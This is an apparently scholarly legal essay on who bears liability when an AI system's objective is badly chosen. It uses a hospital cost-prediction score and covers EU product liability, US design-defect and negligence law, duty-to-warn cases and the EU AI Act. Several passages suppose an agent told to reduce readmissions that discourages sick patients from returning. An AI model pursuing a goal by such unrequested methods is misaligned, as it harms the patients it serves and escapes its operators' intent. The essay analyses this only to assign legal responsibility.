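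The result would probably depend on how the firm presented the product. A firm that claimed to predict "health needs", as many developers of cost predictors did, created an expectation that its product failed to meet. A firm that labelled the output "predicted spending" has a stronger defence, but it should have foreseen that the scores would be used for care programmes, because that use was well known. It is harder to predict whether the smoke-alarm argument would succeed, because a court might decide that the ranking exists to distribute a benefit, not to prevent damage.

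The factor about learning matters more for agents than for a cost model that stays fixed. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If a hospital told an agent to reduce readmissions and it started discouraging sick people from coming back, the agent's maker could not escape liability merely because nobody had programmed that tactic.

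Once a court finds a defect, the firm owes the patient just as much under Article 13 even if the hospital also contributed to the harm. The component maker's defence does not cover finished software, and a contract with the hospital cannot limit what the firm owes the patient.

The firm could argue that the defect arose only when the hospital set the target, after the sale. A manufacturer cannot use this defence when the defect is due to software within its control, and it has control if it can still supply updates. The directive does not settle whether a target entered by the customer is part of the "software" for this purpose.

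Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant. Even before the 2019 study, this defence would probably have failed for the cost score, because anyone with the data could have compared scores with diagnoses. Member states can choose not to offer the defence, and Faegre Drinker reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

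### What the patient has to prove

The directive eases the patient's burden of proof with presumptions, but several of them suit malfunctions better than specification errors. A court presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction causes harm during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes, but the cost score didn't malfunction. A court also presumes a defect when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered, which helps the patient only if such a rule covers the choice of target.

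The disclosure rules are more useful. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the defendant must hand over relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes the product is defective. In a case about a wrong objective, the most valuable evidence may be one line of technical documentation that names the variable the model predicts.

However, this duty falls only on the defendant. An expert would need the hospital's medical records to show that the score passed over sicker patients, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the firm may struggle to get the kind of data that Obermeyer's team had.

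A broader presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. As the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains, a court may then require the patient to prove only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The patient need not explain how the AI system works internally. A wrong target is fairly easy to explain once someone has found it, so a court might refuse to apply the presumption to the defect. The patient needs the presumption more for causation, to show that a better ranking would have prevented the injury. The Finnish and Swedish drafts that Faegre Drinker reviewed omitted the word "excessive", which could make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries.

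### Harm that the directive leaves out

Patients can claim under the directive for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work. National law determines whether they can recover for pain and suffering. Only natural persons can claim, so the hospital could not use the directive to recover money it wasted on a badly targeted programme.

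Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer period could matter to people with chronic diseases, whose complications may develop slowly.

Discrimination, invasions of privacy and pure financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A Black patient who ranked below an equally sick White patient therefore has no claim under the directive unless the ranking also led to an injury. This is a serious gap, since the Obermeyer study found unequal selection of this kind. Someone who loses a loan because a bank chose a bad target would also have no claim for the lost money.

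The same limit applies to agents. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. It notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. Victims of such errors must turn to contract law, discrimination law or national rules on fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive will not help them, because the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

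### Design defects in American law

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and it is less clear there that software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. The cost score did produce its intended result, so even that suggestion does little to support a claim based on a specification error.

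More recent law is more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Choosing a system's objective looks like a design choice.

States use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This would be hard for the patient to show, because the hospital was the customer and got what it ordered, and most patients have never heard of these scores. In 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. A court would probably not apply it to a risk model.

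The other test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff usually has to identify the alternative, though California courts can require the manufacturer to prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks. This test is close to negligence because the court judges the firm's decision by what was foreseeable and feasible.

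A patient harmed by the cost score would have unusually good evidence of alternative designs, because Obermeyer's team had built them. Their avoidable-cost model captured somewhat less of the spending than the total-cost model but more of the chronic illness. Switching to it required only a different label, so the firm could hardly claim that the change was too expensive.

The manufacturer's own later change to the label might be harder to use as evidence. Federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a fix made after an injury to prove that the original design was defective. They could still use it to show that a fix was feasible, if the manufacturer disputed that.

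The firm's best reply is that a model that predicts illness is a different product. A press with a safety guard is still a press, but an illness model is not a safer way to predict cost. This argument is persuasive if the firm sold a cost predictor, but not if it sold a tool for choosing patients. The plaintiff's strongest alternative is a model that predicts avoidable cost, because it would still predict spending.

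### Warnings and built-in checks

If the hospital insists on predicting total cost, the plaintiff needs an alternative design that keeps that target. The firm could have warned the hospital that spending understates some patients' needs, but American law treats a missing warning as a separate kind of defect, so a warning does not count as an alternative design. A warning would have cost little, and before 2019 many hospitals would have learned something from it. But warning the hospital would not help patients protect themselves. Under the Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer also cannot simply warn about a danger that it could reasonably remove through safer design.

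A built-in check would more plausibly count as an alternative design. Suppose the software would not start automatic referrals until someone at the hospital had reviewed the sickest patients it was leaving out. This would work like an interlock that stops a press from starting while its guard is open. But if staff could dismiss the review with one click, it would be little more than a warning. The patient would also have to show that the check would have made a difference, and a hospital under financial pressure might have reviewed those patients and started the referrals anyway.

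Some firms might sell the check as an optional extra. New York's highest court considered a comparable arrangement in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined to buy reversing alarms, and one of its buses backed into an employee in the company's yard. The court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that a product without an optional safety feature is not defective if it is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses and the buyer knows the product well, knows that the feature is available and can weigh the risks of its own use.

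A hospital that thinks its "risk engine" predicts "risk" cannot make an informed choice. To rely on the hospital's refusal, the firm would first have to explain what the score predicts and whom it might miss. The New York rule would give builders a reason to discuss the objective with their customers, which the specification defence largely fails to do.

A check is harder to design for a system that accepts any instruction. The builder of a ranking model can list the likely targets and compare them, but an agent's maker cannot. A plaintiff who argues only that the agent "should have questioned the goal" has not described a design that an expert can test. A limit on the agent's actions, such as requiring approval before it cancels an appointment, is easier to specify. But if approval requests are frequent, people get used to them and approve without reading.

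### Firms that supply only the model

Under Section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable if its component is itself defective and causes harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and the defect causes harm. Merely building a component to the buyer's specifications is not substantial participation.

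In the earlier example, a medical records company orders a cost model from a specialist firm. The model could be sound for budgeting, so it may not be defective in itself. If the specialist firm only delivered the model, the firm would probably not be liable. But it could be liable if its engineers helped decide that a score above the 97th percentile should trigger a referral, because they then helped turn a spending forecast into a decision about care. The same reasoning could distinguish a developer that only sells access to its language model from one that sends staff to build a hospital's agent.

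This rule exposes a supplier to more liability if it asks what the model is for and helps the customer choose a better target than if it asks nothing. The Restatement's commentary reduces this problem by stating that technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation, but a cautious supplier might still prefer not to know what the model is for. EU law gives such a supplier less protection, because its defence for component makers puts the burden of proof on the supplier.

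### Recent American legislation

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It would make little difference to a claim over the cost score, where the firm would blame the hospital's choice of target rather than the software's autonomy. It would matter more if an agent told to reduce readmissions had discouraged patients from returning, because the firm and the hospital could still blame each other but could not argue that the agent had acted autonomously.

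The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover some specification errors that the EU directive does not. An organisation that uses a system would be liable as a developer if it made substantial unauthorised changes or intentionally misused the system. A hospital that chose cost from the vendor's menu of objectives would have done neither, which would leave the vendor as the main defendant. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

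Lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called that autumn for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Their renewed push suggests that Congress had still not passed a general AI liability law. Because the senators focused on misuse, the kind of law they wanted might not help a patient whose hospital and software supplier had both acted in good faith.

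## The case for judging each party by its own care: professional negligence

A hospital and a software firm can both act in good faith and still be careless. In a negligence case, the court considers what each knew, what each could easily have found out, and what each did about it. If the firm warned that spending understates some patients' needs and the hospital insisted on "predicted cost" as the target anyway, the hospital may be liable and the firm may not. If the firm knew of the 2019 findings and didn't disclose them, while the hospital had no reason to suspect a problem, the firm may be liable. If neither gave the target any thought, both may be liable.

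Negligence matches blame to conduct more closely than the specification defence or product liability does. Under the specification defence, a hospital can gain by describing its needs vaguely, but vagueness protects it much less in a negligence case, because the patient's lawyer can ask why nobody at the hospital found out what the score predicted. A careful warning could be a firm's best defence in negligence, whereas under the EU's product liability rules a firm that gave one may owe the patient just as much as a firm that gave none.

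The drawback is that careful people sometimes choose bad objectives. When they do, nobody is at fault and the patient bears the loss.

### Choi's argument for starting with fault

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) argues that fault should be the starting point for AI liability. Choi, a law professor who studies software safety, objects that product liability and much AI regulation focus on a system's features. He thinks this lets engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others", and that the people who design, test and maintain a system should have to account for their work. His theory also covers people who use a pretrained system carelessly.

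Supporters of strict liability argue that it makes builders use what they know about preventing harm, because they pay for the harm if they don't. Choi replies that this works only if builders know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, and that otherwise strict liability just penalizes them. His reply is weak in the case of the cost score, because the manufacturer could easily have tested its target. It is stronger for a general-purpose agent, whose maker can't foresee every goal that users will give it.

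In *AI Malpractice* (2024), a law review article, Choi preferred strict liability for the time being. He reasoned that society did not yet depend on AI and so would lose less if liability discouraged some companies from offering it. He expected courts to move towards negligence as AI became part of ordinary life. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, called his treatment of this point "slightly perfunctory". His argument is also harder to defend for hospital software, which many hospitals already use to find high-risk patients.

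### How courts set the standard of care

In an ordinary negligence case, an American jury decides what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. The answer depends on the job. Choi suggests that courts might expect an AI modeller to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect a person who cleans training data to know as much as a high school or college graduate. Following industry practice helps a defendant but is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), few tugs carried working radios, but a federal appeals court still held tugboat owners liable for not having them, because the radios would have picked up a storm warning.

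Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customary practice of their profession instead of by reasonable care. Jurors may decide only whether the defendant departed from that custom, and may not question whether it is reasonable. The plaintiff normally needs an expert witness to establish the custom. Where practitioners disagree, a defendant who followed a minority school of thought can still win. Choi stresses that a profession may demand more than a jury would on some points and less on others, so this standard is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care.

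A claim over the cost score could depend on which standard the court used. Before the 2019 study, the industry's custom of predicting cost would have protected the firm almost completely if the court deferred to custom. A jury that could question the custom might have found the whole industry careless for not comparing scores with diagnoses. The firm would reply that a reasonable modeller does not have to keep up with cutting-edge research, and Choi accepts this point, but the comparison needed no new technique.

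Treating AI developers as professionals would make them less accountable when the whole industry makes the same mistake.

### Why American courts have mostly rejected "computer malpractice"

The question of professional status came up in *Hospital Computer Systems, Inc. v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The hospital had hired a company in 1985 to create what Judge Wolin described as a custom billing and accounting system. It was unhappy with the result, and when the company sued over the contract, the hospital counterclaimed for malpractice, arguing that computer consultants were professionals in the same sense as doctors, accountants and engineers. The only supporting decision it could cite came from an Indiana appeals court.

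The judge was applying New York law, under which a profession requires extensive training, a licence, a system of discipline and a code of ethics stricter than the standards of the marketplace. Its members must also put social responsibility ahead of financial reward. The judge reasoned that clients have good grounds to place special trust in people bound by such rules, but that computer consultants were not bound by them. He dismissed the malpractice claim and left much of the contract dispute for trial. New York's own courts take the same view. In *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp*, a state appeals court refused to recognise malpractice by computer consultants. It also rejected an ordinary negligence claim because the customer had not identified any duty separate from the contract.

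Choi thinks licences and ethical codes are the wrong test, because medicine and law were poorly organised when courts first gave them special treatment. He would ask whether the work requires judgement under real uncertainty, whether even competent work sometimes causes serious harm, and whether society depends on the service. Sharma (2025) would go further and make AI engineering a licensed profession. In her view, a new standard of care is unlikely to change how developers work unless they also have self-governing institutions and a different culture.

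The lack of a malpractice claim matters more to the hospital than to an injured patient. The judge in the Staten Island case accepted that consultants still have duties under ordinary tort principles, and both that case and *Rosenblatt* were disputes between a business and its customer. A malpractice claim would help the hospital because American law generally stops professionals from disclaiming malpractice in a contract and lets their clients recover purely financial losses, which other negligence claimants usually can't.

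### Losses of money alone

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse to compensate it in negligence cases. Choi gives their main reasons: such losses are hard to measure, they can spread to an almost unlimited number of people, and businesses can allocate them by contract.

A patient who suffers a stroke because a ranking denied her a nurse's attention can claim for the injury and the resulting medical bills and lost wages. As under the EU directive, a hospital that wasted money on a badly targeted programme usually cannot recover its loss, and neither can someone who lost a loan. A minority of American courts might allow such claims if the people at risk formed an identifiable group. A patient who was passed over but stayed well has no claim, because negligence requires an actual injury.

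A recent dispute shows how the economic loss rule affects software customers. In July 2024 a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software caused a worldwide outage, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) that a Georgia judge had let Delta try to prove gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care. But the judge rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, she reasoned that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it.

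According to *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike told FOX 5 Atlanta that its contract would limit any remaining damages to less than $10 million. A hospital that bought ranking software would probably face similar arguments. It would also have a weaker case than Delta, because CrowdStrike's update malfunctioned, while the cost score did what the hospital had ordered.

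### When a builder must question the specification

A firm that suspects the hospital has chosen a bad target must decide whether to say so. American law lets contractors rely on a customer's plans unless the plans are obviously dangerous. English courts have considered whether contractors in this position have a duty to warn.

The leading English case, *Plant Construction v Clive Adams* (1999), arose at a Ford research centre in Essex. Ford hired Plant to install two engine rigs in pits, and Plant subcontracted the work below ground to JMH. As CMS's *Is there a duty to warn* explains, Ford's engineers decided where to put the props supporting the roof. The roof collapsed, and Ford successfully sued Plant, which then sought compensation from JMH.

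JMH put the props where the engineers wanted them. According to Building's *Contractors have a duty to point out any unsafe design flaws*, it did so despite doubts about the scheme. The Court of Appeal held that JMH had a duty to warn of the danger it saw. isurv's *Plant Construction plc v Clive Adams Associates* adds that JMH's site agent and some consulting engineers had said at the time that the props were inadequate, but that this did not remove the duty. A passing expression of doubt may therefore not satisfy the duty.

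Building Law Monthly's *Sub-contractors, Inadequate Work Programmes and the Duty to Warn* states a narrow duty to warn, which applies only if the builder knows that the design is defective and the danger to people is obvious. An earlier decision, *Lindenberg v Canning* (1992), rested on a broader principle. According to CMS's *Contractor's duty to warn restated*, a contractor that carried on without raising its concerns had broken an implied promise to take the care expected of an ordinary, competent builder. Cubby, which knew that the press in *Michalko* was dangerous, would have had difficulty defending itself under either version.

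Courts have kept the duty within limits. In *Goldswain v Beltec* (2015), the owners of a ground-floor flat hired Beltec, an engineering firm, to design the structural work for turning their cellar into living space, and a separate contractor to carry it out. Fenwick Elliott's *Goldswain & Anr v Beltec Ltd & Anr* recounts that a Beltec engineer visited once and saw that the contractor had built the first section of underpinning wrongly. He told the contractor to redo it, handed over the drawings and explained them. The contractor didn't follow the design, and the property collapsed.

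The judge held that a professional must warn of dangers they know about and dangers that a careful member of the profession would have recognised. But a mere possibility of future danger is unlikely to create a duty to warn. When the engineer visited, nothing showed that the contractor was unable to do the work competently, and many other engineers would have done what Beltec did. The owners lost their claim against Beltec, and the contractor, which was at fault, appeared to be insolvent.

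Gatehouse Chambers' *The structural engineer's professional duty to warn and Goldswain v Beltec Ltd* says that courts have consistently found a duty to warn only when the contract required inspection or supervision, or when someone saw an obvious danger and said nothing. CMS's *TCC guidance on contractual duties to warn* suggests that Beltec might have had a wider duty if its client had kept it on during the work.

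These limits would probably protect a firm that delivered a cost model before 2019 and never heard from the hospital again. A firm that hosts the score, retrains it every year and reviews the results with the hospital has taken on something closer to supervision. If it also knows the research, it has good reason to warn the hospital. The firm could still argue that the danger was only a possibility, because a bad target leaves many people without extra care but only some of them come to harm. I expect judges to find that argument less persuasive as the evidence about a particular target grows.

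In both English cases the complaint came from the client. A patient would have to show that the firm owed a duty to patients as well as to its client, which is usually easier in the United States. Choi notes that American courts now tend to recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others.

### The foundations at Robin Rigg

A builder can carefully follow a respected standard and still lose in court if it also promised a result. In 2006 the energy company E.ON hired a Danish contractor, MT Højgaard, to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. The dispute reached the UK Supreme Court as *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017).

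Each foundation had a steel pile just over four metres wide, with a steel section of about 120 tonnes fitted over it and grout filling the gap. The contract required MT Højgaard to follow J101, an international standard from the Norwegian certification agency Det Norske Veritas (DNV). J101 contained an equation for how firmly the grout would grip the steel. One input was the height of the tiny irregularities on the steel's surface, which the standard set at 0.00037 times the pile's radius, or about 0.74 millimetres for a radius of two metres. The figure was roughly ten times too large, so the equation greatly overstated the strength of the joint.

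MT Højgaard relied on the equation and left out shear keys, ridges that help stop the steel from sliding against the grout. DNV itself evaluated and approved the design. The contractor finished in February 2009. Later that year, similar joints began to slip at the Egmond aan Zee wind farm, and DNV discovered its mistake and alerted the industry. The joints at Robin Rigg started to fail in April 2010. The two companies agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million and asked the courts to decide who should pay.

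The trial judge found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent. But the contract's technical requirements included a clause that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years", and he held the contractor liable for breaching it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, calling the clause "too slender a thread" to support such a guarantee. In August 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision, and the contractor had to bear the cost.

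Lord Neuberger noted that the contract described its technical requirements as minimums and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design had to exceed them. He would have reached the same conclusion without those clauses, because nothing in J101 stopped the contractor from assuming a smoother surface. He wrote that each contract depends on its own terms, but that British and Canadian courts generally enforce a promised result even when the customer specified the design. A contractor that agrees to both the design and the result therefore takes the risk that they conflict.

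English law also gives a builder less help than *Spearin* when the contract contains no such promise. In *Thorn v London* (1876), a contractor found that the specified method for building the foundations of Blackfriars Bridge didn't work. The House of Lords refused to hold that the customer had implicitly guaranteed its own specification.

E.ON was right to want foundations that lasted, and the mistake in J101 was in the method for achieving that objective. The decision also depended on contract law. If E.ON could have sued only in negligence, it would have paid for the repairs itself. But the same reasoning could apply to a bad objective. Suppose a software firm agrees to predict cost and also promises that its ranking will "identify the patients most in need". The hospital could sue over the broken promise, however carefully the firm had built the cost model. The firm could avoid this by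 promising only an accurate forecast of spending, and the hospital would then at least know what it was buying. A patient normally could not enforce either promise.

### Reasonable care in choosing a measure

Someone choosing a measure carefully would start with the programme's purpose. They would find out exactly which variable the system predicts and consider who might score low despite needing help. They would then compare the score with another sign of need, such as chronic illness, in past patients' records. That comparison exposed the problem with the cost score. Because patients and treatments change, someone would also need to repeat the check after launch.

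How much of this a court would expect from someone depends on their role. An engineer should know that the predicted variable stands in for something else. Choi calls the choice of labels a matter of judgement and cites a warning by the legal scholars David Lehr and Paul Ohm that people easily forget the limits of what they can measure. A hospital manager should understand what the care programme is for, but does not need to understand machine learning. A manager who couldn't say what the software predicted, like the one in the *Playbook* scenario, would make a poor witness for the hospital.

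The doctor who relies on a score is harder to blame. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes a doctrine under which a skilled professional who stands between a manufacturer and a patient can break the chain of causation. A software firm might therefore argue that the doctor should have caught the error. But doctors see one patient at a time and can't tell from an individual score that the ranking favours people who spend more. The firm would have a better argument against the senior clinicians who approved the tool, since hospitals have a long-standing duty to provide adequate equipment.

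Official guidance is of limited help. Choi notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risks leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risks reliably. The US health department's 2024 rule on decision support tools is more concrete, but it concerns discrimination and does not specify what a hospital's score should predict. Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* describes standard-of-care guidelines on clinicians' use of AI as not yet established by professional groups. The 2025 ruling in Delta's case doesn't help either, because it concerned a faulty update. Without a more specific guideline, a court would have to rely on expert evidence about what a competent person would have checked.

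A patient who proves carelessness must also prove causation. Herbosch compares this problem to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped the patient. He thinks courts can extend the solutions they have developed there to AI.

### Telling a careless objective from an unlucky one

Critics of negligence can object that, without a settled custom, a court cannot tell whether an objective was chosen carelessly or just turned out badly, since almost any objective looks foolish after it has led to harm. Choi concedes that the reasonable care standard works poorly where experts are deeply divided, and that software developers have long failed to agree on what reasonable practice is.

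A court can examine how people chose an objective without deciding which objective was best. Imagine two hospitals that both rank patients by predicted cost and both pass over a patient who later has a stroke. One compared the scores with diagnoses, found a gap, and had nurses review the sickest patients whom the ranking left out. The other accepted the default setting and never asked what it meant. A judge can see that the first hospital took more care. Courts already separate bad results from bad conduct. The foundations at Robin Rigg failed and the property in *Goldswain* collapsed, yet the judges found no negligence by the designers.

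Choi proposes using the customary care standard, which courts developed for fields where experts disagree. It allows several approaches but not conduct that no expert would defend, and it requires experts to explain the custom in court. He also proposes a list of the worst AI development practices, like the existing ones for cybersecurity. Using a ranking without knowing what it predicts would be a good candidate for this list.

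Choi is less convincing when he predicts that AI developers will find it easier to agree on standards because they use similar models, training methods and tests. Developers can agree on how to train and test a model and still disagree about what it should predict. He distinguishes between harm caused by an objective that doesn't match the user's goals and harm caused by a system that accurately reproduces an existing injustice. The cost score caused both kinds of harm, because it missed the hospital's aim by accurately predicting unequal spending.

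Judging organisations by their process also encourages them to produce paperwork. A hospital could record that it had "considered alternative measures" without ever intending to change its target, so a court would need to ask what the hospital would have done if the check had found a problem. With agents, there may be no such record, because someone who gives an agent twenty instructions a day will not test each one against past data, and a court could not reasonably expect them to. Careful use would have to mean limiting what the agent can do and watching for unexpected methods, and courts have little established practice for deciding how much of that is enough.

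## The case for fixing duties in advance: the EU AI Act

Courts apply the specification defence, product liability and negligence only after a person has suffered harm, found out why and sued. Few of the patients passed over because of the cost score could have done that. Hospitals don't tell patients when they decide not to offer them a nurse, and most patients wouldn't have known that software had ranked them. Legislators can assign duties before any harm occurs. The firm and the hospital then know what each must check, and a regulator can step in without waiting for a patient to be injured. The EU took this approach in its AI Act, and Colorado's legislature has also written separate duties for developers and deployers.

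The history of the cost score is good evidence for fixing duties in advance. The manufacturer already had the data that exposed the problem, but no law required it to compare the score with patients' health before selling it. Such a duty would have cost the company little, and it would have protected even patients who could never have proved in court that the ranking injured them.

But a fixed duty helps with a specification error only if it makes someone check whether the objective serves the system's purpose.

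### Who is a provider, and what counts as the purpose

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, days before its main duties would have started. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a consolidated text of the amended Act. Under the Act, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone, including a provider, who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

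The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Regulators look for it in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's sales materials and statements. The deployer's aims don't count. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms in a passage on safety components that the provider determines the purpose. Because sales materials count, a firm whose brochure promises to find "the patients with the greatest needs" would struggle to claim later that it sold only a spending forecast.

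Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists this as the second-highest of four risk levels. High-risk systems include those used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. A public hospital's ranking for extra care is probably covered, though the firm could argue that a care programme isn't "essential", and the same ranking in a purely private hospital probably falls outside this category. The list also includes emergency triage, but care management is not an emergency service.

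A provider can claim an exemption for a system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless the system profiles people. A firm might argue that its score qualifies because it only helps doctors decide, but a system that predicts each patient's spending or illness from their records almost certainly profiles them.

Software can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A model that predicts illness is more likely to qualify as a medical device than one that predicts spending. A firm could therefore face more regulation for choosing the better objective.

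### Why a system's objectives may differ from its purpose

The Act defines an AI system as one that works out from its inputs how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". *Recital 12*, which explains this definition, adds that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" in a specific context. The recital helps determine which software the Act covers. Lawmakers wanted a definition close to those of international organisations and flexible enough for new technology. If the definition had required a system's objective to match its purpose, a firm could have argued that a system with a badly chosen objective wasn't AI.

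The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February 2025 and issued in final form in July, set out how the Commission reads the definition. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), explicit objectives are goals that the developer directly encodes, while implicit objectives are unstated goals that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Both are internal to the system. The intended purpose is external and includes the setting in which people will use the system and how they must operate it.

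Another summary, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, gives optimising a cost function (a mathematical measure that a model is trained to minimise) as an example of an explicit objective, and adds that implicit objectives can emerge from training data or from interactions with the environment. The guidelines illustrate the difference between a system's objective and its purpose with a company's AI assistant, whose objective might be to answer questions accurately, while its purpose is to help a department do its work.

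In these terms, the cost score's explicit objective was to predict next year's spending, and its purpose was to find patients for extra care. If a firm had instead trained a model to copy doctors' past enrolment decisions, the model would also have had an implicit objective of preferring the kinds of patients those doctors had preferred.

Instructions to agents are harder to classify. When a hospital tells a general-purpose agent to "reduce readmissions", the hospital has stated the goal openly, but the developer has not encoded it. Under the Act, such an instruction may matter more as evidence of how the hospital uses the agent than as an objective of the system.

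EU lawmakers therefore recognised the gap in which specification errors occur. But a recital imposes no duties, and the guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. Any duty to close the gap must come from the Act's articles.

### What the provider must check

Several requirements in the Act together come close to making providers of high-risk systems check whether the objective serves the purpose, though no article states outright that anyone must do so.

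Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use, and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and address the remaining risks with safeguards and information for users. Replacing "total cost" with "active chronic conditions" is a feasible design change, so a firm that knew of the problem could not meet this duty with a warning alone.

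Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics that the provider has defined beforehand and that are "appropriate to the intended purpose". Of the article's requirements, this one bears most directly on objectives. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If the purpose is to find patients who need help, a model that forecasts spending almost perfectly can still perform badly in the legal sense. UnitedHealth's public defence, that its model was highly predictive of cost, would not satisfy a regulator who applied this definition.

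Article 10 requires the provider to set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The provider of the cost score would have had to write down that spending represents need. A patient's lawyer would want the technical documentation, which under Annex IV must also record what the system is "designed to optimise for", the rationale for the main design choices and why the performance metrics are appropriate.

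The error could still survive under these rules. Article 10 requires the provider to formulate the assumption but does not explicitly require the provider to test it. Before 2019 a firm could have written "spending is an accepted proxy for need" and cited the Society of Actuaries, which scored such products on how well they predicted costs. A regulator might well have accepted the whole industry's metric as appropriate. Much will depend on the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into specific tests. A standard that measured only how well a model predicts its own target would miss every specification error.

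In most cases, nobody outside the company reviews the objective before launch. For systems that assess eligibility for public services, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, checking its own quality system, documentation and design process against the Act. High-risk medical devices go to an independent assessor.

The provider can also avoid the question by stating a narrow purpose. If it writes in the documents that the system "forecasts patient spending for financial planning", the objective matches the purpose, and the system may not be high-risk. Sales materials limit this tactic because a firm selling to care managers has to tell them what the product will do for them.

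### What the hospital must check

A hospital that buys a high-risk system depends heavily on what the provider tells it. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups. They need not include Annex IV's description of what the system optimises for, because the technical documentation is for regulators and assessors. A careful reader could still infer the target if the instructions reported accuracy as "error in predicted annual cost". The manager in the *Playbook* who thought that a "risk engine" predicted "risk" would at least have had these instructions to consult.

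Article 26 lists the deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and monitor the system. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant to the intended purpose. None of these duties requires it to ask whether cost is the right target, so a hospital that followed the instructions for a score with a badly chosen target would comply with the Act.

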